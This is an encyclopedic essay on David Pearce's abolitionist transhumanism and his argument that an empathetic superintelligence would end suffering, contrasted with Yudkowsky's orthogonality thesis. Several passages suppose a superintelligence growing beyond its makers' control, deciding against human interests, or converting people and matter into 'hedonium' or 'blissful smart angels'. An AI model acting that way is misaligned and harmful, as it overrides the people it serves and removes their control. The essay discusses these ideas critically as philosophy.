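# Abolitionist transhumanism and the expectation that superintelligence would end suffering

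## Abolitionism, superintelligence and the Singularity Institute

Abolitionist transhumanism is the view that technology can and should end all involuntary suffering in humans and every other animal that can feel. It dates from 1995, when the British philosopher David Pearce published an online manifesto that proposed using genetic engineering, drugs and nanotechnology to do this. By 2010–2013, Pearce and some other transhumanists were also arguing that a sufficiently advanced intelligence would act to end suffering of its own accord.

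Some transhumanists expected a mind much more intelligent than ours to end suffering. Most of them thought it would either understand what other beings feel or discover that suffering is bad. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, held that a superintelligence need not be benevolent, because almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).

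### Transhumanism and the abolition of suffering

Transhumanists want to use science and technology to overcome biological limits on human life, including ageing, limited intelligence and low mood. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, traces the word "transhumanism" to the biologist Julian Huxley, who proposed it in 1957 for the belief that humanity can transcend itself as a species, and credits the philosopher Max More with the first modern definition. In *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness* (2025), Pearce told the interviewer Ludwig Raal that transhumanists want a civilisation of superlongevity, superintelligence and superhappiness, and that many of them, perhaps most, fear death above everything else. Abolitionists share these aims but give priority to ending suffering.

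*The Abolitionist Project*, an undated page of definitions on one of Pearce's websites, defines abolitionism as the belief that all forms of suffering should end, with the usual proviso that this means involuntary suffering, which excludes the pain a marathon runner chooses. In a guest post on a transhumanist blog, also titled *The Abolitionist Project*, Pearce (2009) credited Lewis Mancini with the first scientifically literate blueprint for a world without suffering, a 1990 paper in the journal *Medical Hypotheses* that, as far as Pearce could tell, almost nobody noticed. He also wrote that with a different background he would probably call himself a scientifically minded Buddhist. There is some support for the comparison from the Buddhist side. The page of definitions quotes the Dalai Lama telling neuroscientists in 2005 that he would be the first patient for an electrode that removed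 negative emotions, if it carried no risk and left intelligence and the critical mind intact.

Abolitionist writing often moves between three distinct goals: no suffering, more happiness, and the greatest possible happiness. Pearce sketched a scale for Raal that shows how they differ, on which human experience today runs from −10 (agony) through zero (neither pleasant nor unpleasant) to +10 (the best moments of a life).

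On a mood scale where suffering is anything below zero, ending suffering means that nobody's mood falls below zero. A world where everyone's mood stayed between 0 and +1 would fully meet that goal.

Pearce imagines increasing happiness by moving the whole range upwards, to an engineered range from +70 to +100 in which the worst hour is far better than anything people now experience. Beings with this range would still notice when things went better or worse, because the difference between +70 and +100 would guide them as the difference between pain and pleasure guides people now. Pearce calls this "gradients of bliss". Bostrom describes it as a positive programme of "paradise engineering", distinct from what he calls the negative effort to abolish suffering.

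Maximising happiness is a much more demanding aim than abolishing suffering. Someone who took it literally would regard any matter not producing pleasure as wasted, and would want to rearrange it into utilitronium, a hypothetical substance that yields as much pleasure as possible per unit (Pearce also calls it "hedonium"). In *The Abolitionist Project*, a talk with the same title as the blog post and the page of definitions, Pearce (2007) said that maximising superhappiness lacks the moral urgency of abolishing suffering.

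### The hedonic set point and two kinds of utilitarianism

People who win the lottery are usually delighted, but some time later they are about as cheerful or gloomy as they were before. Psychologists call the level to which mood returns the hedonic set point, and the return itself the hedonic treadmill. *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce, 1995), abolitionism's founding manifesto, includes lottery winners and blissful newly-weds among its examples and compares the mechanism to a thermostat in the brain. On this analogy, making someone permanently happier requires changing the set point, just as making a room permanently warmer requires changing the thermostat's setting.

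In the 2007 talk, Pearce cites twin studies as showing that the set point varies from person to person and is partly heritable. He also cites studies suggesting that people are typically neither more nor less unhappy six months after an accident that leaves them quadriplegic than they were before. The idea of a set point does not require such a full recovery, since a set point can be partly heritable and still move after a lasting injury. Pearce allows in the same passage that prolonged, uncontrolled stress can lower it. The concept explains why abolitionists look to biology. If mood returns to a level that genes largely fix, then better laws, more wealth and longer lives will not on their own make people much happier.

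In *The End of Suffering* (2006), an article in the magazine *Philosophy Now*, Power finds an early version of the worry in the life of John Stuart Mill, one of the founders of utilitarianism. While depressed in his early twenties, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about, and realized that he would not.

Most abolitionist arguments come from utilitarianism, a family of moral theories. Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) explicitly formulated its greatest happiness principle, which holds that actions are right insofar as they tend to produce the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, called classical utilitarianism, the best outcome has the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. Negative utilitarians give reducing suffering priority over creating happiness, and the strictest of them think only suffering matters.

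Classical and negative utilitarians could disagree about whether a town should hold a fireworks display. Several thousand people would enjoy the evening a little, but the noise would terrify a few people and many of the dogs. A classical utilitarian adds up the enjoyment, subtracts the terror and approves the display if the result is positive and no alternative does better. A negative utilitarian gives priority to the terror and does not accept that mild enjoyment can make up for it, however many people share it.

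Classical and negative utilitarianism often recommend the same thing in everyday matters. Raal, who leans towards the classical view, points out that Peter Singer, probably its best-known living advocate, has spent most of his effort on poverty and factory farming, because relieving misery brings the largest gains. Pearce describes himself as a negative utilitarian, and wrote in the 2009 post of an overriding responsibility to abolish suffering. Bostrom's history classes him more broadly as a hedonistic utilitarian. According to the page of definitions, all negative utilitarians are abolitionists, but some abolitionists are not utilitarians of any kind.

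### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

A superintelligence would outperform every human at nearly all cognitive work, including law, engineering, medicine, military planning, persuasion and computer design, as a pocket calculator already does at long division. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, whom Bostrom quotes, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

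Savings in a bank grow in a similar way, because each year's interest earns interest of its own. The comparison understates Good's idea, because the bank's rate is fixed, while a mind that improved its own design might also become better at improving it, so the rate would rise.

Many transhumanists call the expected upheaval "the singularity", a word that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used in 1958 when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized it in a 1993 paper, in which he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Transhumanists never had to believe in a sudden singularity, though. When Bostrom wrote in 2005, some thought it likely, and others thought that artificial intelligence would probably never bring any very sudden change.

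Pearce and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what a superintelligence would be. In his conversation with Raal, Pearce distinguished three conceptions. The first, which he links with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is a fusion of humans with their machines. The second is software that rewrites itself and grows beyond its makers' control, which is how the Singularity Institute understood the intelligence explosion. Pearce prefers the third, which he calls full-spectrum superintelligence, a conscious mind that understands the experiences of others as well as logic and mathematics. He expects it to come from humans who edit their genes and put chips in their brains. He doubts that today's kind of digital computer will ever be conscious, and said so as early as 2009. So when Pearce predicts how a superintelligence will behave, he usually means our remote descendants, while Yudkowsky usually means a machine.

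### The people and organisations

The Extropy Institute, the oldest of the transhumanist bodies in this history, grew out of the magazine *Extropy*. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue in 1988 and founded the institute in 1992. It ran conferences, but Bostrom thinks its email list was perhaps more important, since many people first came across transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. The group's politics were clearly libertarian at first.

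David Pearce (born 1959) came to the subject from philosophy, which he had studied at Brasenose College, Oxford. A writer for *The New Atlantis*, reporting from a transhumanist conference at Harvard, counted him among the movement's "more prominent figures" but found little new in his talk. According to his biography on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, he is on the advisory board of the Center on Long-Term Risk.

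Nick Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher who taught at Yale and later directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In early 1998 he and Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which has used the name Humanity+ since 2008. They wanted it to include transhumanists of all political views and to be more academically respectable than the existing movement. Bostrom produced its *Transhumanist FAQ*, with contributions from Pearce, More and others, and by 2005 the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. Pearce, himself an abolitionist, lists the association on his page of definitions among organisations committed to an abolitionist agenda. Bostrom describes it as a general umbrella for transhumanist groups and interests, which suggests a looser commitment.

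In 2006, Bostrom told Power that the basic idea of the abolitionist project was plausible and that abolishing all suffering on Earth was feasible in the long term, given enough wisdom, which he called "a big if". Like several others in this history, he had ties to more than one camp. He co-founded a transhumanist association with the leading abolitionist, and he also wrote about the danger that superintelligence could pose to human survival.

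The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a non-profit think tank, was founded in 2004 with the stated purpose of promoting the ethical use of technology to expand human capacities. Pearce is one of its fellows, and in February 2013 it published an interview with him, *Hedonic Zero*.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In 2005 Bostrom described him as an independent scholar trying to work out how to program a "human-friendly AI", a problem that could become a matter of life and death once anyone was able to build such a machine. Yudkowsky has since become much more pessimistic. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

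### Tool, agent and safety

The claim that AI will end suffering can mean at least three things. It can mean that AI will be a tool for relieving suffering, like a pump that delivers morphine at the rate a nurse has set. It can mean that AI will itself aim to end suffering, like the nurse who has decided that the patient ought not to be in pain. It can also mean that AI will end suffering and leave the sufferers alive, which good motives don't guarantee, since a well-meaning nurse can still give a fatal dose.

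The tool claim holds that artificial intelligence would give people the means to end suffering if they chose to. Pearce has made claims of this sort since at least 2007, when he said that growing computer power and nanorobots could in theory allow people to re-engineer even the oceans so that the animals in them did not suffer. In 2025 he spoke to Raal of combining "super-smart AI-powered nanobots" with gene drives, which are genetic constructs that spread through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance allows. In both cases humans or their descendants make the decision, and the machines need not care about anything, however intelligent they are.

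The agent claim is that a superintelligence would itself choose to end suffering, without being instructed to. People have held it with very different degrees of confidence. In the 2007 talk Pearce mentioned "the controversial claim that superintelligence entails superempathy" but was careful not to rest his case on it. Two years later he wrote that a superhuman capacity for empathy would make universal compassion more likely but would not guarantee it. A reader has to check each time whether an author means that superintelligence entails compassion or only makes it more likely, and whether the mind in question is a computer or an enhanced human being.

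The safety claim is that human beings would not be harmed if a superintelligence ended suffering. This does not follow from the agent claim, because an empty planet or one converted into utilitronium would also contain no suffering. Pearce has been open about this. He told Raal that he would press an off-switch for all suffering if one existed, although in practice he wants the law to protect the sanctity of life. He also described the spread of hedonium through the universe, which classical utilitarianism seems to require, as "civilization-destroying".

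The terms "sentience-friendly" and "human-friendly" help to separate the agent claim from the safety claim. A sentience-friendly superintelligence serves the well-being of all sentient beings, while a human-friendly one serves humans in particular, which is the kind of friendliness that interested Yudkowsky. Humans are a small minority of Earth's sentient animals, so a superintelligence that weighed all of them impartially might well decide some questions against us. Someone can therefore be confident that a superintelligence would be compassionate and still have reason to fear it.

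## How superintelligence entered the abolitionist programme, 1998–2012

In his 1995 manifesto, Pearce expected people to end suffering themselves, but by 2012 he was writing about an intelligence explosion. Nearly all the sources for this change are his own talks, essays, blog posts and interviews. In them, advanced intelligence can be a tool, a moral agent or an accelerator. As an accelerator, an intelligence explosion would bring the necessary technology forward by decades or centuries, and people might still decide what to do with it.

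### Bostrom's questions and the Transhumanist Declaration

Pearce was slow to think of himself as a transhumanist. He told an interviewer, Timeship Buddha, that he had associated the movement with free-market libertarianism and the American West Coast, rather than with utilitarian ethics and "a welfare state for bunny rabbits". In 1997 Bostrom, then a postgraduate philosophy student in London, read the manifesto and got in touch. In an interview with Aron Vallinder (2011) for the Swedish magazine *Manniska Plus*, Pearce recalled that Bostrom had "fired off several incisive questions" and that the two had later met. Bostrom then proposed an umbrella organisation for transhumanists. Pearce hesitated because he doubted that overcoming suffering was central to a transhumanist agenda, but Bostrom persuaded him. Both accounts are Pearce's own, given years later, and neither includes Bostrom's questions.

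The World Transhumanist Association, founded in 1998, put abolitionists in the same organisation as people mainly interested in longer life or artificial intelligence. The Transhumanist Declaration dates from the same year and was revised in 2009. Pearce's essay collection *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (2017) quotes its commitment to "the well-being of all sentience", which includes humans, other animals and "any future artificial intellects".

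Pearce has cited this commitment many times as common ground between abolitionists and other transhumanists. It is weaker than abolitionism, since someone can want all sentient beings to do well and still accept some suffering for the sake of other things. In 1998 the shared moral code included artificial minds only as possible beneficiaries, whose suffering would count if they could suffer. It gave artificial intelligence no role in ending the suffering of others, whether as a tool, an accelerator or an agent. The clause about artificial intellects had little immediate application for Pearce, who doubted that ordinary computers would ever be conscious.

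### The Abolitionist Society

Little information survives about organised abolitionism in the 2000s. Pearce's biography on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page lists two organisations. He directs BLTC Research, which dates from 1995, and is honorary president of the Abolitionist Society, which he co-founded in 2002 with Pablo Stafforini, Sean Henderson and Jaime Savage.

The society was active six years later, in January 2008, when it published a conversation with Pearce (Abolitionist Society, 2008). The interviewer, "SH", presumably Henderson, had become an abolitionist after reading the manifesto. Pearce complained that some very clever people still put the project on the "lunatic fringe", and called members of the society and of the World Transhumanist Association honourable exceptions. The society was probably small. The conversation does not indicate how many members it had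 or what else it did, and *Suffering Abolitionism* (2024), a survey of abolitionist initiatives by Systemic Actions for the Alleviation of Suffering, has no entry for it, although the survey covers BLTC Research, two Facebook groups with roughly 7,000 and 500 members, and several newer organisations.

In the 2008 conversation, Pearce discussed computers as a tool. He thought ending suffering looked discouraging as a political problem but "rosier" as an engineering one, especially given the exponential growth of computer power. He had first seen how the project might reach marine animals when he read *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler's 1986 book on molecular nanotechnology. But he did not want abolitionists to wait for machines. He said it would be "morally lazy" to trust in "some kind of technological determinism", and he called for a large, institutionally funded research programme backed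 by a global consensus.

### The Abolitionist Project (2007)

Pearce adapted *The Abolitionist Project* from invited talks he gave in 2007 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at a charity conference on happiness. He argued that ending suffering is technically feasible, that it is morally urgent whether or not one is a utilitarian, and that it will happen, though more slowly than it should. The technical argument is about brains and genes. Pearce compared three methods and ranked them by how likely people are to adopt them.

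Wireheading, in which implanted electrodes stimulate the brain's pleasure centres directly, is the least likely option. The pleasure is as rewarding after two days as after two minutes. But wireheads have no wish to bring up children, so natural selection would work against the practice. Someone in uniform bliss also stops responding to their surroundings. Designer drugs might avoid these problems, but parents would then have to medicate every child from birth, and Pearce doubted that even the most ardent abolitionist would propose that.

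Pearce preferred genetic engineering. A small minority of people are hyperthymic, meaning extremely happy by ordinary standards but not manic. Their moods still rise and fall with events, and they tend to be energetic and productive. Pearce suggested making everyone hyperthymic, and then perhaps adding extra copies of the genes responsible, to raise the hedonic set point far above its present range. The hedonic treadmill would still return people to their set point after good or bad events, but at this higher level.

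Superintelligence is marginal in the text as Pearce reprinted it. It first appears in a list of things that futurists want but that will not make people happier by themselves, along with eternal youth, unlimited wealth and virtual reality. Later he says that it would be prudent to aim for superintelligence as well as superhappiness, and gives this as his reason for keeping some variation in mood. Advanced machines have a larger role in his speculation about the far future, when people might hand over everything unpleasant or mundane to "inorganic supercomputers, prostheses and robots" and enjoy uniform bliss after all. This would work only if the machines could detect and avoid damage without feeling pain, as a robot can already avoid acid. Pearce thought it likely that they could.

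All of these uses make AI a tool, and the talk's aside about superempathy carries no weight in the plan.

### From tool to accelerator, 2009–2010

Two years later, Pearce gave superintelligence a larger role in the project. Over five days in the spring of 2009, he set out his case and answered readers' questions in *A World Without Suffering?* (Pearce, 2009) and the posts that preceded it on the blog *Sentient Developments*. The manifesto had given a timescale of a thousand years. Pearce now wrote that, given the growth of computing and biotechnology, the project could in theory be finished in two or three centuries or less, although he thought society would probably take longer.

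When a reader asked about a welfare system for animals, Pearce replied that by the end of the century people should have enough computing power to "micromanage an entire planetary ecosystem". He referred readers to the Singularity Institute and Ray Kurzweil for the implications of exponential growth in computing, but said he was slightly more cautious about timescales. He cited the institute to support optimism about what computers could do and did not discuss its worries that they might harm people. Here again he treated AI as a tool, whose use would depend on what "our value system dictates". He thought it unlikely that people would use this power systematically for all sentient life by then.

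In the same week, a reader asked Pearce whether enhanced beings might dominate ordinary humans as humans dominate other animals. Pearce thought the worry misplaced, because our descendants' godlike powers would most likely come with a godlike capacity for empathy. The next day he wrote that "a sufficiently Godlike superintelligence won't tolerate even a pinprick's worth of pain" in a posthuman paradise. Of the documents in this history, this is the earliest in which he explicitly describes superintelligence as a moral agent. In the next sentence he predicted that we are going to become gods, or at least demigods. So the superintelligence he had in mind was a descendant of ours, and he was predicting what people would want once they had changed themselves.

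Pearce's opening post includes a fallback for anyone who thinks that posthumans will be as selfish as we are. In that case, he wrote, abolitionists should develop technology that makes kindness almost effortless. For example, if meat grown from cells tasted as good as factory-farmed meat and cost no more, few consumers would deliberately choose the cruel version, since few people are malicious. Pearce thought the same reasoning could extend to the whole living world. The argument requires only weak benevolence and good technology, so it would hold even if every prediction about superhuman compassion proved wrong.

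By February 2010 Pearce had put the Singularity on his agenda by name. In a preview of a talk for the British transhumanist group Humanity+ UK, he promised to discuss how the abolition of suffering was connected with "the (contested!) prospects of some kind of technological Singularity". Most of the preview, though, is about managing ecosystems. He conceded that even a medium-sized wildlife park would require enormous computation by the standards of the time, but pointed out that food chains have only about half a dozen levels and that a habitat has only a handful of predators on which the rest depends. He concluded that the problem was computationally tractable within the century, at a cost of perhaps several trillion dollars or more.

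The idea that superintelligence could speed up the end of suffering appears in a reader's comment under The New Atlantis's critical report on the 2010 Harvard conference. A later commenter attributed the comment to Pearce, and its content fits his views. The writer expected technology to make a world without cruelty possible over the next few centuries, or sooner if Singularity theorists were right. He was cautious about the earlier date but hoped his scepticism was misplaced.

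Another commenter in the same thread took a much harsher view. Linking to "Just Destroy Nature", an essay on Robert Wiblin's blog, the commenter wrote that destroying nature would become possible at some point after an intelligence explosion, and that a utilitarian would then be morally obliged to do it. Both commenters expected greater intelligence to provide the means, but one wanted to redesign wild animals and the other wanted to get rid of them. Abolitionists would therefore still have had to decide what they ought to do with superintelligence.

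Pearce also published "Top Five Reasons Transhumanism Can Abolish Suffering" in 2010. An abstract on Pablo Stafforini's website, labelled as AI-generated, lists gene editing for mood and pain, laboratory-grown meat, and fertility control for wild animals, and adds that an intelligence explosion through a "friendly Singularity" may accelerate the arrival of a future without suffering. An AI-generated summary is weak evidence of Pearce's exact words or of how confident he was, but the quotation marks suggest that the phrase is his, and the sense matches the comment from the same year. If the summary is accurate, the paper presents the Singularity as a way to speed up a plan that still consists mostly of genetics, cultured meat and ecosystem management.

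The word "friendly" matters here because Yudkowsky thought that an intelligence explosion would not be friendly by default. Someone could therefore believe that a friendly Singularity would speed up the end of suffering without believing that such a Singularity was likely.

### The 2011 interview: superintelligence without happiness

In January 2011 Vallinder asked Pearce how the abolition of suffering fitted in with the rest of transhumanism. Pearce answered that superintelligence, indefinite youth, immersive virtual reality and unlimited abundance would not leave us significantly happier "unless we also recalibrate our hedonic 'set-point'". He said that none of these disables the hedonic treadmill. He was repeating his claim from 2007, which seems at odds with his growing interest in the Singularity at the time.

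Pearce argued that if a superintelligent machine gave everyone a mansion, perfect health and a life of 500 years, people would get used to it, as lottery winners get used to their money. As evidence, he pointed to how little sign there is that people are more contented than hunter-gatherers were, despite thousands of years of material progress. He said that computer power grows exponentially while happiness "stagnates". He added that almost a million people kill themselves each year and about twenty times as many attempt it.

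This evidence is too weak for the conclusion. Nobody measured the moods of prehistoric hunter-gatherers, and Pearce had admitted in 2007 that the comparison was hard to prove without sophisticated brain scanning. He relied instead on indicators such as suicide rates. But in the same talk he observed that suicide typically becomes rarer in wartime. Few people would conclude that wars make a population happier, so suicide rates evidently depend on more than average mood. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that more wealth and cleverness do not automatically raise a set point that depends largely on genes.

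The narrower claim also leaves room for superintelligence to speed up the end of suffering. A superintelligence that only made people rich would leave their set points where they were, but one that worked out how to change the relevant genes safely might end suffering far sooner than human researchers could. Even then, somebody would have to want the change and carry it out. Pearce told Vallinder that genetically programmed well-being is the "backdrop" to other transhumanist visions, rather than a rival to them. If his argument is right, however, suffering will not disappear as a side effect once a civilisation is intelligent enough.

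Elsewhere in the interview he contrasted Kurzweil's "digital nirvana" with Yudkowsky's "dark forebodings", and asked whether a post-biological superintelligence would be "human-friendly – or better, sentience-friendly". He did not answer the question or predict that such a machine would be compassionate, so the agent claim appears less in the interview than in the 2009 blog posts.

None of the dated titles before 2011 on Pearce's own list of his works mentions superintelligence or a Singularity. The list has the talks "What is Empathetic Superintelligence?" and "The Biointelligence Explosion and the future of sentience" for 2011, and "An Organic Singularity?" for 2012.

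### The biointelligence explosion (2012)

The second of the 2011 talks shares its title with *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce 2012), a chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses*, an academic collection from Springer. Pearce later revised the essay (his 2017 book dates it 2012/2016), so the printed chapter is the safer guide to what he thought at the time. In it he applied Good's idea of intelligence that improves itself to human beings, whom he called "recursively self-improving organic robots".

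Pearce described a slow process and a fast one. In the slow process, parents choose among embryos by genetic screening, and later edit them. Since most parents would like their children to be bright and cheerful, intelligence and hedonic set points both rise from one generation to the next. More intelligent generations then design still more intelligent ones. Pearce expected this to take "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years", and said it would not amount to a "Biosingularity". Each round of improvement takes a generation, so if a generation is about 25 years, three centuries allow only twelve rounds.

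In the fast process, adults edit the genes in their own bodies, so progress does not have to wait for children to grow up. They start with single genes, then move on to clusters and eventually hundreds at a time, using "narrow" AI, meaning software that is very good at a limited job. A biohacker, Pearce's term for such a person, would simulate the likely effects of a proposed change, adjust it and run the simulation again before making the edit. If the edit improved her memory or reasoning, she could help build better software and choose her next edit more skilfully. With better software she could attempt a more ambitious change, and so on. Only a small fraction of the participants would need to understand DNA in detail, because the rest could use editing tools with friendly interfaces, as most people use computers without knowing machine code.

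Pearce used a gene that affects learning to illustrate the need for software. Researchers led by Joe Tsien had given mice extra copies of the gene for a brain receptor called NR2B. The mice learned better, but they also seem to have become more sensitive to pain. A person who wanted the better learning without the added sensitivity might add a version of another gene, SCN9A, that raises the pain threshold. That second change could have side effects of its own, which might call for a third. The number of possible combinations soon becomes too large for anyone to work through unaided.

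His dates were fairly loose. By the end of the next decade, he wrote, home gene-manipulation kits would cost a trivial amount, and "later this century" an enhanced person would have software to monitor and edit every gene in every region of the brain. He did not estimate how long each cycle would take or how much it would add to anyone's intelligence. Without those estimates, it is hard to judge whether the process would be explosive, because growth that feeds on itself can still be slow if each cycle takes years.

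The chapter gives some reasons to expect slow rounds. Pearce acknowledged that a proper trial of radical enhancement in long-lived humans would take decades, and that comparisons are difficult because everyone except an identical twin is genetically unique. He also noted that variation in single letters of DNA explained only a small percentage of the variation in measured IQ, so an editor could achieve little with the known variants. He expected biohackers to get around the problem of trials by going ahead without official approval, and thought accidents and personal tragedies were probable until people had mastered the biology of pleasure and pain. Unofficial experiments on single people, each with a different genome, are arguably a poor way to find out which edits work.

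In this scheme, people use narrow AI to edit themselves and also improve the software, which speeds up their next improvement. The edited people are the moral agents, and the chapter later argues that they would be benevolent.

Pearce expected the superintelligence to be our descendants, though he accepted most of the case that software can improve much faster than we can. He agreed that programs run exponentially faster than genes evolve, and that programmers can copy them without limit and edit, test and debug them easily. According to Pearce, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky concluded from this that human programmers would soon become redundant. He replied that people could use the same software by putting digital intelligence on chips inside their own bodies, so any advance in AI would also extend what they could do. He expected "symbiosis with AI followed by metamorphosis, not simple replacement",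 and thought that the line between biological and artificial intelligence would blur.

He also believed that a digital computer would lack the consciousness that a full-spectrum superintelligence needs. In his view, computers had made no progress towards consciousness from the ENIAC of 1946 to IBM's Watson. He rejected the common assumption that consciousness appears at some level of complexity and then intensifies as complexity increases. Our most intense experiences, such as agony and panic, are among the oldest in evolutionary terms, while the language and abstract thought that distinguish us are so faint that we hardly experience them. On this evidence, making a computer more intelligent would not make it feel anything.

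Pearce's argument does suggest that intelligence and intensity of feeling can vary independently. The claim of no progress toward machine consciousness is less secure, because there is no agreed way to measure it. But even if Pearce was right that computers will never feel anything, it isn't obvious that humans would stay in charge of the process. His biohackers depend on AI that can predict what a new gene will do in a human brain, and software that capable might also be good at designing software. Pearce held that consciousness is "computationally fundamental", so unconscious machines could not bootstrap themselves to full-spectrum superintelligence. But the machine that worried Yudkowsky would not need full-spectrum superintelligence, because it could be better than its makers at engineering and planning without understanding what pain is like.

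## The argument that a mind which understands suffering would end it

Pearce gives his main reason for expecting a superintelligence to be kind in his 2012 chapter, *The Biointelligence Explosion*, under the heading "Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?" He argues that it does, because a mind that fully understood other beings would feel their pain as if it were its own, and a mind in pain tries to make the pain stop. This is a stronger version of the agent claim than the one he made in 2009, when he offered no guarantee of compassion.

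### The talk on empathetic superintelligence

Pearce had tried out much of the material in a talk, "What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?". His *Talks on the Abolition of Suffering* lists it at Conway Hall in London on 29 January 2011. Humanity+ UK includes it in the programme for its 2011 conference at the same hall, along with a talk by Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute on survival "in the margins of the singularity". PhilArchive added the abstract, *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?* (2011), on 18 March. The slides cite a journal article dated 25 January, so Pearce finished them no earlier than the week of the talk.

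Pearce, in *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, called IQ tests "mind-blind" because they don't measure the ability to understand other minds, which he argued made humans so successful. People can follow thoughts of the form "I think that you hope that she believes", sometimes five or six levels deep, and this lets them cooperate, bargain and deceive. In his view, a superintelligence would have this ability to a far higher degree and without our biases, and would weigh every point of view impartially, including a bumblebee's.

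In one slide, Pearce addressed the objection that "empathetic intelligence" is just agreeableness, a personality trait. He answered that reading other minds is cognitively demanding. But he added that evolution had warped this skill to serve our genes, and that a partial, selective understanding of other people also makes for better interrogators and torturers. "'Imperfect' empathetic intelligence is dangerous," he concluded. So in 2011 he already accepted that a mind can understand a good deal about suffering and use that knowledge to cause more of it.

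Pearce's remedies were mostly biological. The drug MDMA (ecstasy) makes people trusting and affectionate, but it wears off quickly and may leave heavy users more irritable than before. Pearce preferred to let parents choose genes associated with empathy, and eventually to give children mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people feel on their own bodies the touch they see on someone else's. He also asked whether the equivalent of a "hug drug" could tame a dangerous artificial intelligence. He answered "maybe", but probably not if the machine resembled a conventional digital computer, because its friendliness would then depend on inspired programming.

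The talk says that benevolence must be intelligent, rational and systematic to be effective. The 2012 chapter makes the much bolder converse claim that enough intelligence of the right sort brings benevolence with it.

### The argument step by step

Pearce did not set his argument out as a list. Its strongest form is something like this:

1. Intelligence includes representing the world accurately, so a mind that cannot represent some part of the world is to that extent less intelligent.
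2. The pain of other beings is part of the world.
3. To represent a pain fully is to feel how bad it is.
4. Anyone who feels a pain as their own is moved to stop it.
5. A superintelligence with no gaps in its understanding would represent every pain within its reach fully, and would give its own pain no special weight.
6. Therefore it would act to end all the suffering it could reach.

The claim that pain is part of the world is fairly easy to accept. Pearce assumes that mental states are physical states. If they are, a toothache happens at a particular place and time, and a complete science has to account for it. He thinks a mind ignorant of other beings' experiences doesn't deserve to be called superintelligent, any more than one ignorant of the second law of thermodynamics does.

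The claim that one must feel a pain to represent it needs more defence. Pearce imagines a tribe of people blind from birth who reason flawlessly. One of them takes a drug that gives him visual experiences, and he becomes convinced that they are important. He is right, but no amount of logic would persuade the others, because they lack the experience on which the concepts depend. Pearce thinks that someone who knows all the neurochemistry of agony but has never felt any is in a similar position.

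Pearce (2020) adds that being awful is part of what agony is, writing in *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, "Agony that doesn't inherently matter isn't agony." On this view, anyone who believes that another creature's agony doesn't matter is making a factual mistake, because they leave out the feature that makes it agony.

He uses the example of a hand in a fire to explain why feeling leads to action. People pull the hand out without first asking whether an "ought" can follow from an "is", because, in his view, the "ought" is already in the pain. This differs slightly from the argument that a superintelligence would discover a moral truth about suffering, since here the pain itself is supposed to motivate the action.

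Pearce saw that this alone doesn't lead to universal compassion. People may all want their own happiness without wanting everyone else's, and Genghis Khan, as he remarks, "wasn't trying to spread universal bliss". He therefore adds an argument from impartiality. Each of us behaves as though the world centred on us, which Pearce considers a delusion that natural selection favoured because it helped our ancestors spread their genes. He argues that a superintelligence would not share this delusion, so it would have no reason to care more about a fire under its own hand than about one under anyone else's.

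His conclusion is more tentative than the heading suggests. "Perhaps", he writes, such a mind would carry out "some sort of metaphorical hand-withdrawal" for all the suffering it could reach. Near the end of the chapter, he says that people tend to imagine superintelligence as having their own cognitive style, and that the only honest answer is probably "we simply don't know".

The conclusion does not make humans safe either. Pearce says that a full-spectrum superintelligence could not wantonly hurt anyone, but that it might "optimise your matter and energy into a blissful smart angel". He finds it unclear how a benevolent superintelligence could want "omnivorous killer apes" to go on walking the Earth. In the talk he compared the change to education, which replaces babies with adults without killing any babies, but this is reassuring only if the smart angel would still be the same person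 as the original human.

### Minds that feel nothing

Pearce concedes that the Singularity Institute's view, that intelligence can serve almost any goal, holds for machines without feelings. He describes a powerful digital computer that is a "zombie" in the philosophers' sense, meaning that it feels nothing, however cleverly it behaves. Its programmers could give it the goal of turning all matter into utilitronium, or into "dolorium", matter arranged to suffer as much as possible, and it would pursue either goal "without the slightest insight" into what it was doing.

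He argued that a zombie would be less formidable than it sounds. It could not predict people by calculating what every atom in their brains would do, because the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe. Without insight into other minds, it would be vulnerable to the "low cunning of Machiavellian apes", by which he meant humans.

But a machine can predict what people will do without simulating every atom. Pearce observes that nobody needs a theory of mind to predict that Fred will walk to the bus stop again today, and that statistical software can predict some collective behaviour. He admits that his argument "isn't decisive" and recommends agnosticism about whether robots will ever match human mind-reading. If they can, the argument from understanding applies to only some of the minds that might gain great power over us.

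### From understanding a pain to wanting it to stop

Even if the superintelligence is conscious, the argument still depends on what "representing" a pain means. A doctor who once had a kidney stone knows what her patient is going through far better than a colleague who has only read about it. She isn't in agony as she examines him, but she can use her memory of agony to understand his.

If superintelligence requires only this kind of understanding, a superintelligent mind might know exactly how bad every pain is without feeling any of them as its own. It might still care, as the doctor presumably does, but the comparison with the burning hand no longer explains why. If full understanding instead means being in the same pain, it's unclear why intelligence should require it, since feeling every patient's pain would not make a doctor better at diagnosis.

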